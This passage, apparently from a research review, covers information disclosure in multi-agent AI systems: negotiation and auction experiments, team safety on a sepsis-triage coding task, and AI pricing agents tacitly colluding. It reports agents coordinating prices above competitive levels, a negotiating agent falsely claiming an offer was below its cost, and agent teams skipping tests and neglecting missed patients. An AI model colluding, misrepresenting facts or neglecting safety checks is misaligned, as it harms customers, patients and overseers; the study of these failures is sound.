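The agents' reactions help explain these differences. When they saw only the last moves, they always cooperated after mutual cooperation and always defected after only one player had defected. After mutual defection, each agent cooperated 49% of the time, so a pair would return to mutual cooperation about a quarter of the time and then stay there. Seeing an opponent's poor record hinders this recovery because it gives an agent a reason not to forgive.

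After mutual defection, agents always cooperated if they saw that they and their neighbours had often cooperated, and never did if they saw that all had rarely done so. A governor can therefore help cooperation recover faster by showing agents good records and leaving out bad ones.

This works partly because the agents infer nothing from a missing record. The published prompt doesn't mention a governor. The theory assumes that agents know the governor's policy, and agents who knew it would soon learn to treat a missing record as a bad sign. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would remain if the agents knew the policy.

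The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. Agents consistently defected on their first move, but when the prompt told them to act as if they were taking part in the scenario, they cooperated about half the time. Chen and colleagues replaced numerical records with the words "rarely", "sometimes" and "often" because agents reacted too strongly to particular percentages. They ran each policy only ten times.

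*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) notes that the governor learned its policy in advance, so an operator wouldn't have to keep retraining it. The paper also describes a related model by Chen and Heydari, in which a governor changes who interacts with whom while agents imitate their more successful neighbours. The faster the agents imitate, the harder it is to preserve cooperation. Both results come from controlled simulations, so they don't show what would happen in a real organisation.

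### Seeing what other agents want

An agent that bargains for someone needs to know what its own side will accept. If the other side's agent also knows, it can ask for more. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested this trade-off with ten recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. They instructed each agent to maximise its own gain and compared three levels of disclosure:

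- With the least information, agents knew only their own values or costs.
- With coarse information, they also knew something general about the other side, such as which of two goods it preferred.
- With full information, they knew the other side's exact values or costs.

In the first setting, two agents traded two resources and could exchange up to eight messages. Suppose the first has four spare units of wood, and values wood at 5 a unit and stone at 95. The second has four spare units of stone, and values wood at 55 and stone at 45. If they swap all four units, the first gains 360 and the second gains 40, for the highest possible total of 400. But if the second agent knows these values, it can see that the first would give up a lot of wood for a single stone. If the second demands all four units of wood for one stone, it gains 175 and the first still gains 75, but the total drops to 250.

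Moving from coarse to full information had opposite effects on different models in the same 90 markets.

| Model | Share of possible gains with coarse information | With full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

The two models that already found nearly all the gains lost some of them when they learned the exact values. Learning the values helped the other two, which had more room to improve. In markets where the second agent had more to gain from hard bargaining, GPT-6 Sol made more than twice as many counteroffers demanding a larger share at the expense of the total under full information. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total, while the first agent's fell by 22.5.

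The number of such demands doesn't predict the outcome by itself, though. GPT-6 Luna also made more of them with full information, but its total gains still rose.

In the second setting, a buyer and a seller bargained over the price of one item. Any deal created the same total gain, so Erdogan and colleagues scored how evenly the two sides divided it. An equal split scored 1, a 90–10 split scored 0.36, and no deal scored 0. With up to six messages, full information raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 but cut Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17.

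Grok 4.7's agents reached more deals with full information (100% compared with 80%), but the deals were very lopsided. Sellers got 98.7% of the gain when they made the first offer and 17.4% when the buyer did. A designer who cared only about total gains would therefore choose full information for these agents, while one who cared about fairness would choose coarse information.

### Auctions where good trades fail

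The third setting was an auction in which three buyers and three sellers submitted prices at the same time and could not revise them. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. If the bid in a pair was at least as high as the asking price, the pair traded at the midpoint between the two.

Giving agents full information lowered total gains for nine of the ten models. Claude Opus 5.5's agents fell from 94.6% of the possible gains to 64.1%, and Grok 4.7's fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. Claude Sonnet 5's lost less than two points, and only Gemini 3.7 Flash's improved.

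The agents lost these gains because, with exact values, sellers generally asked for more and buyers offered less. The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, and those pairs could have produced over 99% of the possible gains. Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and the seller's cost is 40. If the buyer bids 45 and the seller asks for 75, they don't trade, and they lose a possible gain of 40. The losses were largest in markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade would have created a large gain.

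This is a coordination failure like those in the theory. When both sides know the value and the cost, any price between the two can be an equilibrium. If the buyer expects the seller to ask for 60, its best choice is to bid 60, and if the seller expects a bid of 60, its best choice is to ask for 60. They can't work out which price to expect from the value and cost alone. A mediator could solve this by recommending a price, but the auction experiment had no mediator.

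### When does more detail help?

Full information was more useful when trades were harder to find. With ten resources instead of two, nine of the ten models achieved higher gains with full information than with coarse information, while GPT-6 Sol did about the same with either. GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8% of the maximum to 80.4%. Knowing which goods the other side prefers is enough to find a good swap of two resources, but not to choose among the many possible combinations of ten. The ten-resource test used variations on only six markets, and adding resources also changed how much each side could gain by bargaining hard.

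Agents can also make up for missing information by talking. When Erdogan and colleagues raised the limit from two messages to twelve, GPT-5.1's gains rose by 30.6 percentage points when agents had the least information and by only 2.8 when they had full information. But what agents say isn't always reliable. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 wrongly said that an offer of 25 was below its cost. It later turned down 26, so both sides missed a profitable deal.

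Information may help agents partly by preventing plain mistakes. In bargaining, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making offer in 8 of 90 negotiations with the least information, 5 with coarse information and none with full information. In most of these cases, it recommended rejecting the offer in its written explanation.

The researchers also paired different models with each other. In trade, full information raised the gains of Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 by 11 to 24 percentage points, depending on the type of market. It lowered the gains of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash by almost 10 points in two of the three types and made little difference in the third. In auctions, all six pairings did 5 to 15 points worse with full information, including those with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had done better with full information when every agent was a copy of it. A platform that tests its disclosure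 policy on copies of one model could therefore get the wrong answer for a mixed market.

### Giving the information to a mediator instead

Erdogan and colleagues also tried a version of the trading game where the agents didn't negotiate. A third copy of the same model received the information and proposed a trade, with instructions to maximise the total gain. Each agent then privately accepted or rejected it. The researchers tested four models on the 30 markets where the second agent had more to gain from hard bargaining.

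With full information, the mediator came close to the highest possible total. Agents negotiating directly did best with coarse information. Exact values made their bargaining worse but helped the mediator, which didn't pass them on. With less information, direct negotiation beat the mediator, because the agents could learn about each other by talking, while the mediator had only the information it was given.

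Of these experiments, this one is closest to the mediators in the theory, but it is an easier test. An agent that rejects the proposal gets no trade, so it only has to check whether the deal is better than nothing, whereas an agent in the two-route game can ignore its recommendation and take the other road. The researchers also gave the mediator the agents' true values, which a real platform would often have to ask for. The objective, the instructions and the way agents communicated all changed along with who had the information, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

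### How much do the experiments say about the theory?

Both November studies are evidence against showing agents everything by default. Ilami and Heydari advise asking first what behaviour greater visibility will spread. That is a sensible question, but Erdogan and colleagues' results suggest the answer depends on the model as well as the game. In the same trading markets, the policy that was better for GPT-6 Sol was worse for Claude Sonnet 5.

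Erdogan and colleagues ran the models at a low reasoning setting, and the models might respond differently at a higher one. The study's margins of error reflect differences between markets, but not between repeated runs of the same market.

Both studies compare only a few disclosure policies, so their results don't show how much better the best policy would be. In the two-route game, for instance, a researcher who compared only full disclosure with no disclosure would miss the whole gain from private messages. Neither study computes a Bayes correlated equilibrium (BCE) or tests obedience.

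### Shared information in teams with one goal

Agents that share an owner and a goal don't need a mediator to overcome conflicting interests, but they can still fail as a group because none of them takes responsibility for the whole result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with five Claude models and looked for ways to make teams as safe as a single agent doing the same work.

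In one task, a project manager and eight coders built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget allowed treatment for at most 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 of them had sepsis.

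The teams generally gave less weight to safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 points or less for the other two models.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several changes. The table shows the estimated increase in the share of cases caught, compared with the original team.

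| Change to the team | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) |
| A shared safety document | 15 |
| One coder as safety lead | 26 |
| Both the document and the lead | 32 |

For comparison, using a single agent instead of a team raised the share by 24 points.

The safety document is the closest of these changes to a public signal, because the manager wrote down what the whole system had to achieve and shared it with every coder. It helped, but inconsistently across models, and it didn't fix the main problem. In the original teams, agents often didn't run the finished program on real data, so they didn't find out how many patients it missed. When they did find out, they were less likely than a single agent to try to fix it.

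The document had little effect on testing, noticing harm or trying to fix it. Differences in these behaviors explained about 76% of the safety lead's effect but only 6% of the document's. The researchers infer that the document instead made each coder more cautious within its own part of the work.

The safety lead had permission to change any file in the project, which a mediator can't provide through information alone. The most reliable approach combined that authority with a clear statement of the goal. This approach also worked fairly well when teams built a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, bringing four of the five models to within a few points of a single agent. Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind.

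The size of the gap between team and single agent was hard to predict. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task, at 3 points. The study covers only Claude models, and another Claude model judged from the transcripts which agents had tested the program or tried to fix it.

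## Can limiting information stop AI agents from colluding?

In the prisoner's dilemma experiments by Chen and colleagues, a governor increased cooperation by choosing which past records each agent saw. Everyone in that game gained from cooperation. When the agents are sellers, though, cooperation means high prices for their customers. A marketplace operator might therefore want to prevent cooperation by showing sellers less about each other.

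Tacit collusion means holding prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. It requires sellers that compete repeatedly and are few enough for each one's price to matter to the rest. The theory of large crowds can't explain it, because no agent in such a crowd has a noticeable effect on the others. A seller that keeps its price high gives up customers it could win today by undercutting its rivals. It does this only if it expects rivals to punish an undercut by lowering their own prices later, and they can punish only the price cuts they notice.

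### How patient do colluding sellers have to be?

Suppose two firms each choose a high or a low price every month. If both choose the high price, each earns 10. If both choose the low price, which is the competitive outcome, each earns 4. If only one chooses the low price, it earns 16 and the other earns 2. In any single month, a firm earns more by choosing the low price, whatever the other firm does.

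Now suppose each firm charges the high price until it sees a cut, and then charges the low price forever. Let δ be the weight a firm gives to next month's profit compared with this month's. A firm that cuts its price earns 16 once and 4 a month after that, so it prefers not to cut if

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 16 + 4δ/(1 − δ),

which is true when δ is at least 1/2. In general, the threshold is (D − C)/(D − N), where D is the profit from undercutting, C the profit from colluding and N the profit from competing.

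If rivals see a cut only after k months, the firm earns 16 for k months before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/2. Rivals may also miss some cuts. If a rival notices each cut with probability ρ, the threshold for δ is (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N)), which is 1/(1 + ρ) with these numbers (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*).

| What the rival sees | Lowest δ that sustains the high price |
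|---|---|
| Every cut, after one month | 0.50 |
| Every cut, after six months | 0.89 |
| Every cut, after a year | 0.94 |
| Half of all cuts, after one month | 0.67 |
| One cut in ten, after one month | 0.91 |

George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that secret price cuts are the main threat to collusion, and that sellers often have to infer them from the customers they lose. He pointed out that governments help colluding suppliers when they open sealed bids in public, because every bidder can then see who undercut whom.

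Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, added false alarms. In a simplified version of their model, the two firms see a shared report on the market but not each other's prices. The report is always bad if one of them has cut its price, but weak demand also makes it bad 10% of the time when neither has. If δ is 0.9, the firms can still collude by charging the low price for two months after each bad report and then returning to the high price. They spend a sixth of their time in price wars although neither ever cheats, and their average profit falls from 10 to 9. If false alarms occur 30% of the time, each price war has to last four months, and the average profit falls to about 6.7. If they occur more than about 44% of the time, no punishment can deter cheating.

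Delay alone may do little against patient firms, though. A firm that discounts future profits at about 13% a year values a dollar of next month's profit at 99 cents. Two such firms could sustain the high price even if each saw the other's cuts only after five years. Delay matters more with many sellers: with ten equal sellers, 11 months is enough to make undercutting worthwhile, assuming that any seller can win every customer by undercutting and that competition leaves no profit. Both calculations assume a stable market in which the firms expect to keep facing each other, so they probably overstate how easily real firms can collude.

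### When colluding sellers gain from knowing less

In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (2018), Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky showed that hiding members' individual prices and sales from each other can raise a cartel's profits. They noted that several real cartels had gone to some trouble to do this. Their result challenges the view that sellers who want to collude should want to see as much as possible.

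This is because information about rivals also helps a firm choose the best moment to cheat. Suppose two firms each have a home market and collude by staying out of each other's. Demand in each market is strong or weak with equal probability. A firm that enters the other's market gains 16 if demand there is strong and 4 if it is weak. The home firm loses customers and notices straight away, so collusion ends. This costs the intruder 3 every month after that. If δ is 0.8, that future loss is worth 3 × 0.8/0.2 = 12 today.

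A firm that can see demand in the other market will enter when that demand is strong, because the gain of 16 is more than 12. A firm that can't see it expects to gain only 10, so it stays out. Hiding the information lowers the patience needed for collusion from 0.84 to 0.77. In the two-route game, agents told "B" obeyed for the same reason, since they had to judge a good case and a bad case together.

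This argument holds only if the home firm can detect an intruder without shared data. Otherwise, the older view still applies. An operator therefore has to distinguish records that expose past price cuts from information about current conditions, which a seller could use to choose the most profitable time for a cut. Hiding the records makes collusion harder, but hiding current conditions can make it easier.

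### What happened when governments published prices

Publishing prices also helps buyers compare them and switch sellers more readily, which makes undercutting more profitable. Suppose this raises the undercutting firm's profit in the example from 16 to 19, and that firms unable to look up their rival's prices notice half of all price cuts.

| Who can compare prices | Lowest δ that sustains the high price |
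|---|---|
| Sellers only | 0.50 |
| Sellers and buyers | 0.60 |
| Neither | 0.67 |
| Buyers only | 0.75 |

Publishing prices to everyone makes collusion easier if nobody could compare them before, and harder if sellers could already compare them. Field studies have found both effects.

In 1993, the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged, after discounts, for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. It hoped to strengthen competition, but average prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, as Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Baltzer Overgaard (1997) reported in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* They concluded that neither an economic upturn nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the increase. This is one industry before and after a change, with no proper control group, but it fits Stigler's argument well because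 the authority made previously private discounts visible to rivals.

*Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2019) has a stronger design. In 2012, Chile required petrol stations to post their prices on a government website. The policy reached different regions at different times, so Luco could compare stations already covered with those that weren't yet. Disclosure raised margins by about 9% on average, and the effect was weaker where consumers searched more.

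From 2015, an Israeli law made large supermarket chains post the price of every item in every store online. Itai Ater and Oren Rigbi (2023), in *Price Transparency, Media, and Informative Advertising*, compared the affected prices with several control groups and found that they fell by 4% to 5%. Supermarkets could already send staff to check a rival's shelves, so shoppers probably learned more from the online prices than the chains did.

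None of these governments tried the arrangement in the last row of the table, which lets buyers but not sellers compare prices. An online platform could at least try it.

### RealPage as a mediator

RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords, is the closest real example of a mediator that informs sellers. The US government sued it in August 2024 and added six landlords to the case in January 2025. The complaint, reprinted in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), alleges that landlords agreed to share private data and to use the software in ways that aligned their rents. RealPage estimated that it had at least 80% of the market for this kind of software.

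According to the complaint, RealPage collected each unit's rent after discounts, the length and status of its lease, and the building's expected occupancy, with nightly updates. Advertised rents reveal much less. Discounts are the kind of secret price cut that Stigler thought would undermine collusion. RealPage also tracked whether landlords followed its recommendations and encouraged them to accept them automatically. It told one landlord that rivals' data could reveal a chance to raise a rent by $50 on a given day instead of $10.

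RealPage took much of the data directly from the software landlords used to manage their leases. That removes one obstacle in Dai and Merotto's model, where a mediator has to give firms a reason to report honestly.

The proposed settlement separates two uses of data. "Runtime" means a landlord's use of the software to price particular units, and "training" means building the models behind it. The Department of Justice describes these limits:

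- At runtime, RealPage may not use nonpublic data from competing properties, subject to limited exceptions.
- In training, it may use only data that is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases.
- It may not train its three current supply and demand models with a geographic variable narrower than a state. For future models trained on nonpublic data, the variable may not be narrower than the whole country.
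- It may not survey the market for nonpublic data to use in its pricing products, and it faces tight limits on passing competitors' data to a landlord.

Under other terms, landlords must be free to reject a recommended rent, and each must choose its own settings for automatic acceptance. Any limit on how far rents can move must be the same for increases and decreases. The Department of Justice also requires RealPage to remove or redesign features that limited price decreases or aligned prices between competing users.

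The exceptions could matter a great deal. In comments on the settlement, the American Antitrust Institute (AAI, 2026) asked how much owner-entered data RealPage could still use at runtime, and why using competitors' data this way fits the settlement's goals.

The government filed the proposed judgment in November 2025. In May 2026, it published its response to public comments, but the court had not yet approved the judgment, according to PRIA's *DOJ Clamps Down on RealPage's Rent-Hiking Algorithm Shenanigans* (2026). RealPage has to follow the terms while the court decides. Once the court enters the judgment, it lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for the first three years, and the government can extend the monitoring by up to 18 months.

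Related cases have continued. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), filed in July, concerns a proposed judgment against Willow Bridge, one of the landlords. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states has argued that the federal settlement doesn't resolve their claims. In a separate class action, a court in Tennessee approved settlements that will pay renters nearly $360 million, according to Strupp (2026) in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

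In the two-firm example, a 12-month delay would not stop patient firms from punishing each other. The runtime ban therefore probably matters more than the age limit on training data, because it stops the software from reacting to what a rival is charging now. The age and geographic limits mainly make the models less precise about local conditions. The settlement leaves advertised rents public, so landlords and their software can still track them.

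A mediator that recommends prices doesn't have to favour sellers. *Information Design in Smooth Games* (Smolin and Yamashita, 2026) derives the best private price recommendations for two competing firms when demand is uncertain, for any weighting of consumers' interests against the firms' profits. The recommended prices follow simple linear formulas, but the formulas can change abruptly when the weight on consumers changes slightly. The model covers a single round, so the firms can't punish each other. Still, it suggests that a regulator should examine the objective of pricing software as well as its data, since a small change in that objective could shift prices across a whole market.

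### Do AI sellers need to see each other's prices?

Most experiments on AI sellers build on *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer. According to Garra (2026) in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and nobody told them to collude.

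The researchers compared a cautious prompt, which told agents not to undermine profitability, with an aggressive one, which reminded them that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both, but were much higher with the cautious prompt. To test whether fear of retaliation mattered, the researchers went back to earlier points in finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with worries about a price war. The agent then chose higher prices.

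Garra repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same difference between prompts, but with lower prices overall. With the cautious prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% with the aggressive one. The agents reacted only weakly to each other. When a rival's price had been higher by 1, an agent's next price was higher by about 0.08 with the cautious prompt and 0.17 with the aggressive one. Agents therefore reacted less with the prompt that led to higher prices, the reverse of what Fish and colleagues found. However, most of Garra's runs had settled by the time these measurements began, so agents had few price changes to react to.

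Unlike those two studies, Keppo and colleagues varied what the agents could see. They used a similar market, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92, and ran the agents on a 32-billion-parameter open model derived from DeepSeek-R1. When both agents were patient and saw each other's past prices, they settled at 1.80, or 22% above the competitive price. When one of them could see only its own prices, sales and profits, the average price fell to 1.58, or 7% above the competitive price.

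In a typical run, the agent without data kept its price at 1.60 and didn't respond when its rival tried a higher price. The better-informed agent eventually settled at 1.55 to take some of the other's customers. This fits the earlier formula, in which a firm's temptation to undercut depends on how much its rival can observe, so the firm with more data can undercut unnoticed.

But the temptation to undercut doesn't explain why prices fell so far. In this market, the best undercut of a 1.80 price raises a seller's profit by only about 11% for one round, while a return to competition lowers it by about a third. At the level of patience the researchers told the agents to use (δ = 0.95), undercutting doesn't pay even if the rival notices only 2% of cuts. More likely, the agent without data never saw its rival's attempts to raise the price, so it couldn't join in. Seeing each other's prices may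 help AI sellers agree on a high price, besides helping them catch cheats.

Results with another model were less encouraging. When Keppo and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, hiding prices from one agent lowered the average price only from 57% to 42% above the competitive level. Both averages, 2.31 and 2.09, are higher than a monopolist would charge. Hiding the data therefore saved customers money but also brought prices closer to the monopoly level, which would have raised profits by about a third if both sellers charged those averages. There were only five runs of each kind, compared with ten for the other model.

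The experiment also didn't test a pair in which neither agent could see the other's prices, which is the situation a marketplace would create by hiding prices from all its sellers. The results for agents with unequal data can't be assumed to apply there. Two equally uninformed sellers might compete harder, or they might each settle at a high price and have no reason to change it.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three to eight sellers had identical costs. Sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without a direct channel, sellers matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings.

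Closing the private channel was not enough, because the listings gave the agents another way to coordinate. Matching prices don't prove collusion by themselves, since competing sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price. Anthropic calls the behaviour collusion but doesn't say how far the matched prices were above cost.

### Measures that leave information alone

Competition authorities rarely rely on hiding information. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the existing measures against collusion into sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance. Limits on information are one part of market design. The table compares several measures researchers have tried on AI sellers, with prices as percentages above or below the competitive level.

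| Change | Agents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seller can't see its rival's prices | DeepSeek-R1 derivative | +22% | +7% |
| One seller can't see its rival's prices | GPT-5-mini | +57% | +42% |
| One seller cares only about current profit | DeepSeek-R1 derivative | +22% | +10% |
| A simpler learning program replaces one seller | DeepSeek-R1 derivative | +22% | +2% to +8% |
| Instruction to avoid collusion | GPT-5-mini | +57% | −29% |
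| Warning that the market is monitored | DeepSeek-V3.1 | +17% | +7% |
| Hidden charge for overpricing | DeepSeek-V3.1 | +17% | +2% |
| Extra seller with random prices | DeepSeek-V3.1 | +17% | −4% |

Only the top two rows change what agents know. The rows for DeepSeek-V3.1 come from Garra, who ran each condition seven times, and the others come from Keppo and colleagues. The studies used different models and prompts, so we can't use the table to rank the measures precisely.

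Changing the prompt had the largest effect but is probably the hardest measure to enforce. Telling GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion brought its prices down almost to cost, well below the competitive level for this market. But a firm that profits from high prices has no reason to add that instruction, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that a regulator could check whether it had. Warning DeepSeek-V3.1 about monitoring had a weaker effect, and six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price.

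Garra's penalty changes the agents' payoffs. In each round, the program adds any overcharge to a running total, then deducts a share of that total from the agent's profit. That share rises as prices approach the monopoly level. The penalty follows work by Joseph Harrington, who found that fixed fines don't change the price a cartel eventually settles on, while damages that grow with the overcharge do. The agents never learned the rule and saw only their lower profits. A real regulator would need to estimate the competitive price to use this penalty, which requires knowing a good deal about costs and demand.

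Other penalties require less information. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations by Chica and others in which learning programs paid a penalty for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. Programs that all raised their prices together would never pay the penalty, so it presumably works by discouraging any of them from raising prices first.

Sanctions on AI agents also raise problems that sanctions on people don't. Idowu and colleagues point out that it can be very hard to show which part of an agent's training led to collusion. An owner can also replace a penalised agent with a slightly altered copy that has no record. Penalising the owner avoids this replacement problem. It might also help to spare the first agent or owner to report a scheme, because each member then risks being punished if another reports it first.

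Variety among sellers can make collusion harder, depending on how the sellers differ. Keppo and colleagues found that a large model and a smaller one colluded almost as strongly as two large ones, pricing 21% above the competitive level. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one gradually followed. Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error and don't reason in words, failed to settle on a common price with the language models.

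Adding sellers helped less than the published figures suggest. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, but these percentages all use the competitive price for two sellers, and that price falls as sellers enter. By the study's demand formula, prices were about 46%, 23% and 15% above the correct benchmarks. The three sellers settled at 2.00, exactly the price a monopolist owning all three would choose. In another treatment, Garra added a seller that set random prices and did adjust the benchmark for it. The other two sellers' prices fell below that benchmark, but the extra seller also added ordinary competition, so the treatment doesn't show how much of the drop came from disrupting collusion.

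### What a filter can do

Hiding rivals' prices makes cheating harder to detect, but it doesn't hide the sales that cheating takes from rivals. In the market that Keppo and colleagues used, if a seller's rival charges 1.80 and the seller undercuts it by the most profitable amount, the seller takes about a third of the rival's sales. With steady demand and only two sellers, the rival would notice that loss without seeing any prices. Hiding prices works better when demand is erratic or when the lost sales are spread over many rivals. But collusion is already harder in those markets, so hiding prices helps least where collusion is easiest, in markets with few sellers and steady demand.

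It also matters which information is hidden. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which the European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing future price increases that they weren't bound to carry out. Rivals could use these announcements to coordinate, even though customers couldn't rely on them. A marketplace could similarly block messages about planned prices and withhold records of individual discounts, with little harm to buyers.

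Hiding current prices is riskier because buyers need them to find better offers. The Israeli evidence suggests that helping buyers compare prices can lower them. If AI agents shop for many buyers and check every offer, published prices could become more useful to buyers than they were in Chile, where the effect on margins depended on how much people searched. Nobody has yet tested this prediction in a market of AI buyers and sellers.

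An operator could show prices only to buyers, but a seller can still learn them through leaks between agents or by requesting quotes through an agent that poses as a buyer.

Regulators should always have access to the information that a filter hides from agents. Idowu and colleagues describe how electricity regulators search bids and prices for suspicious patterns, such as prices that move too closely together. If a marketplace hides prices from sellers, it should keep a complete record that an outside authority can inspect. Otherwise, the marketplace may be the only party able to detect collusion, and it may not want to detect it if it earns a commission on sales.

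Filtering also can't remove a tendency that similar agents share. Anthropic found that copies of a model often make the same choice even when they have many options. In one test, 18 of 30 agents gave a new code branch the same name. If every seller uses the same model and that model tends to choose high prices, prices can stay high without any seller watching another. This may be why GPT-5-mini's prices stayed above the monopoly level even when one agent couldn't see its rival's. The tendency isn't fixed, though. Both agents priced close to cost when the researchers told them to care only about current profit.

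Hiding prices may still weaken a shared tendency over time by changing which agents are profitable to use. If rivals are slow to notice a price cut, an owner gains more by switching to an agent that undercuts them. This depends on owners comparing agents and being willing to switch, which the experiments did not test because they kept the same agents throughout.

A marketplace can test whether its sellers' agents need to see rivals' prices to collude by running them in a simulated market twice, once with those prices visible to every agent and once with them hidden from every agent. If prices fall when they are hidden, a filter is worth considering. If they stay high, the marketplace will need penalties, different instructions or different sellers.
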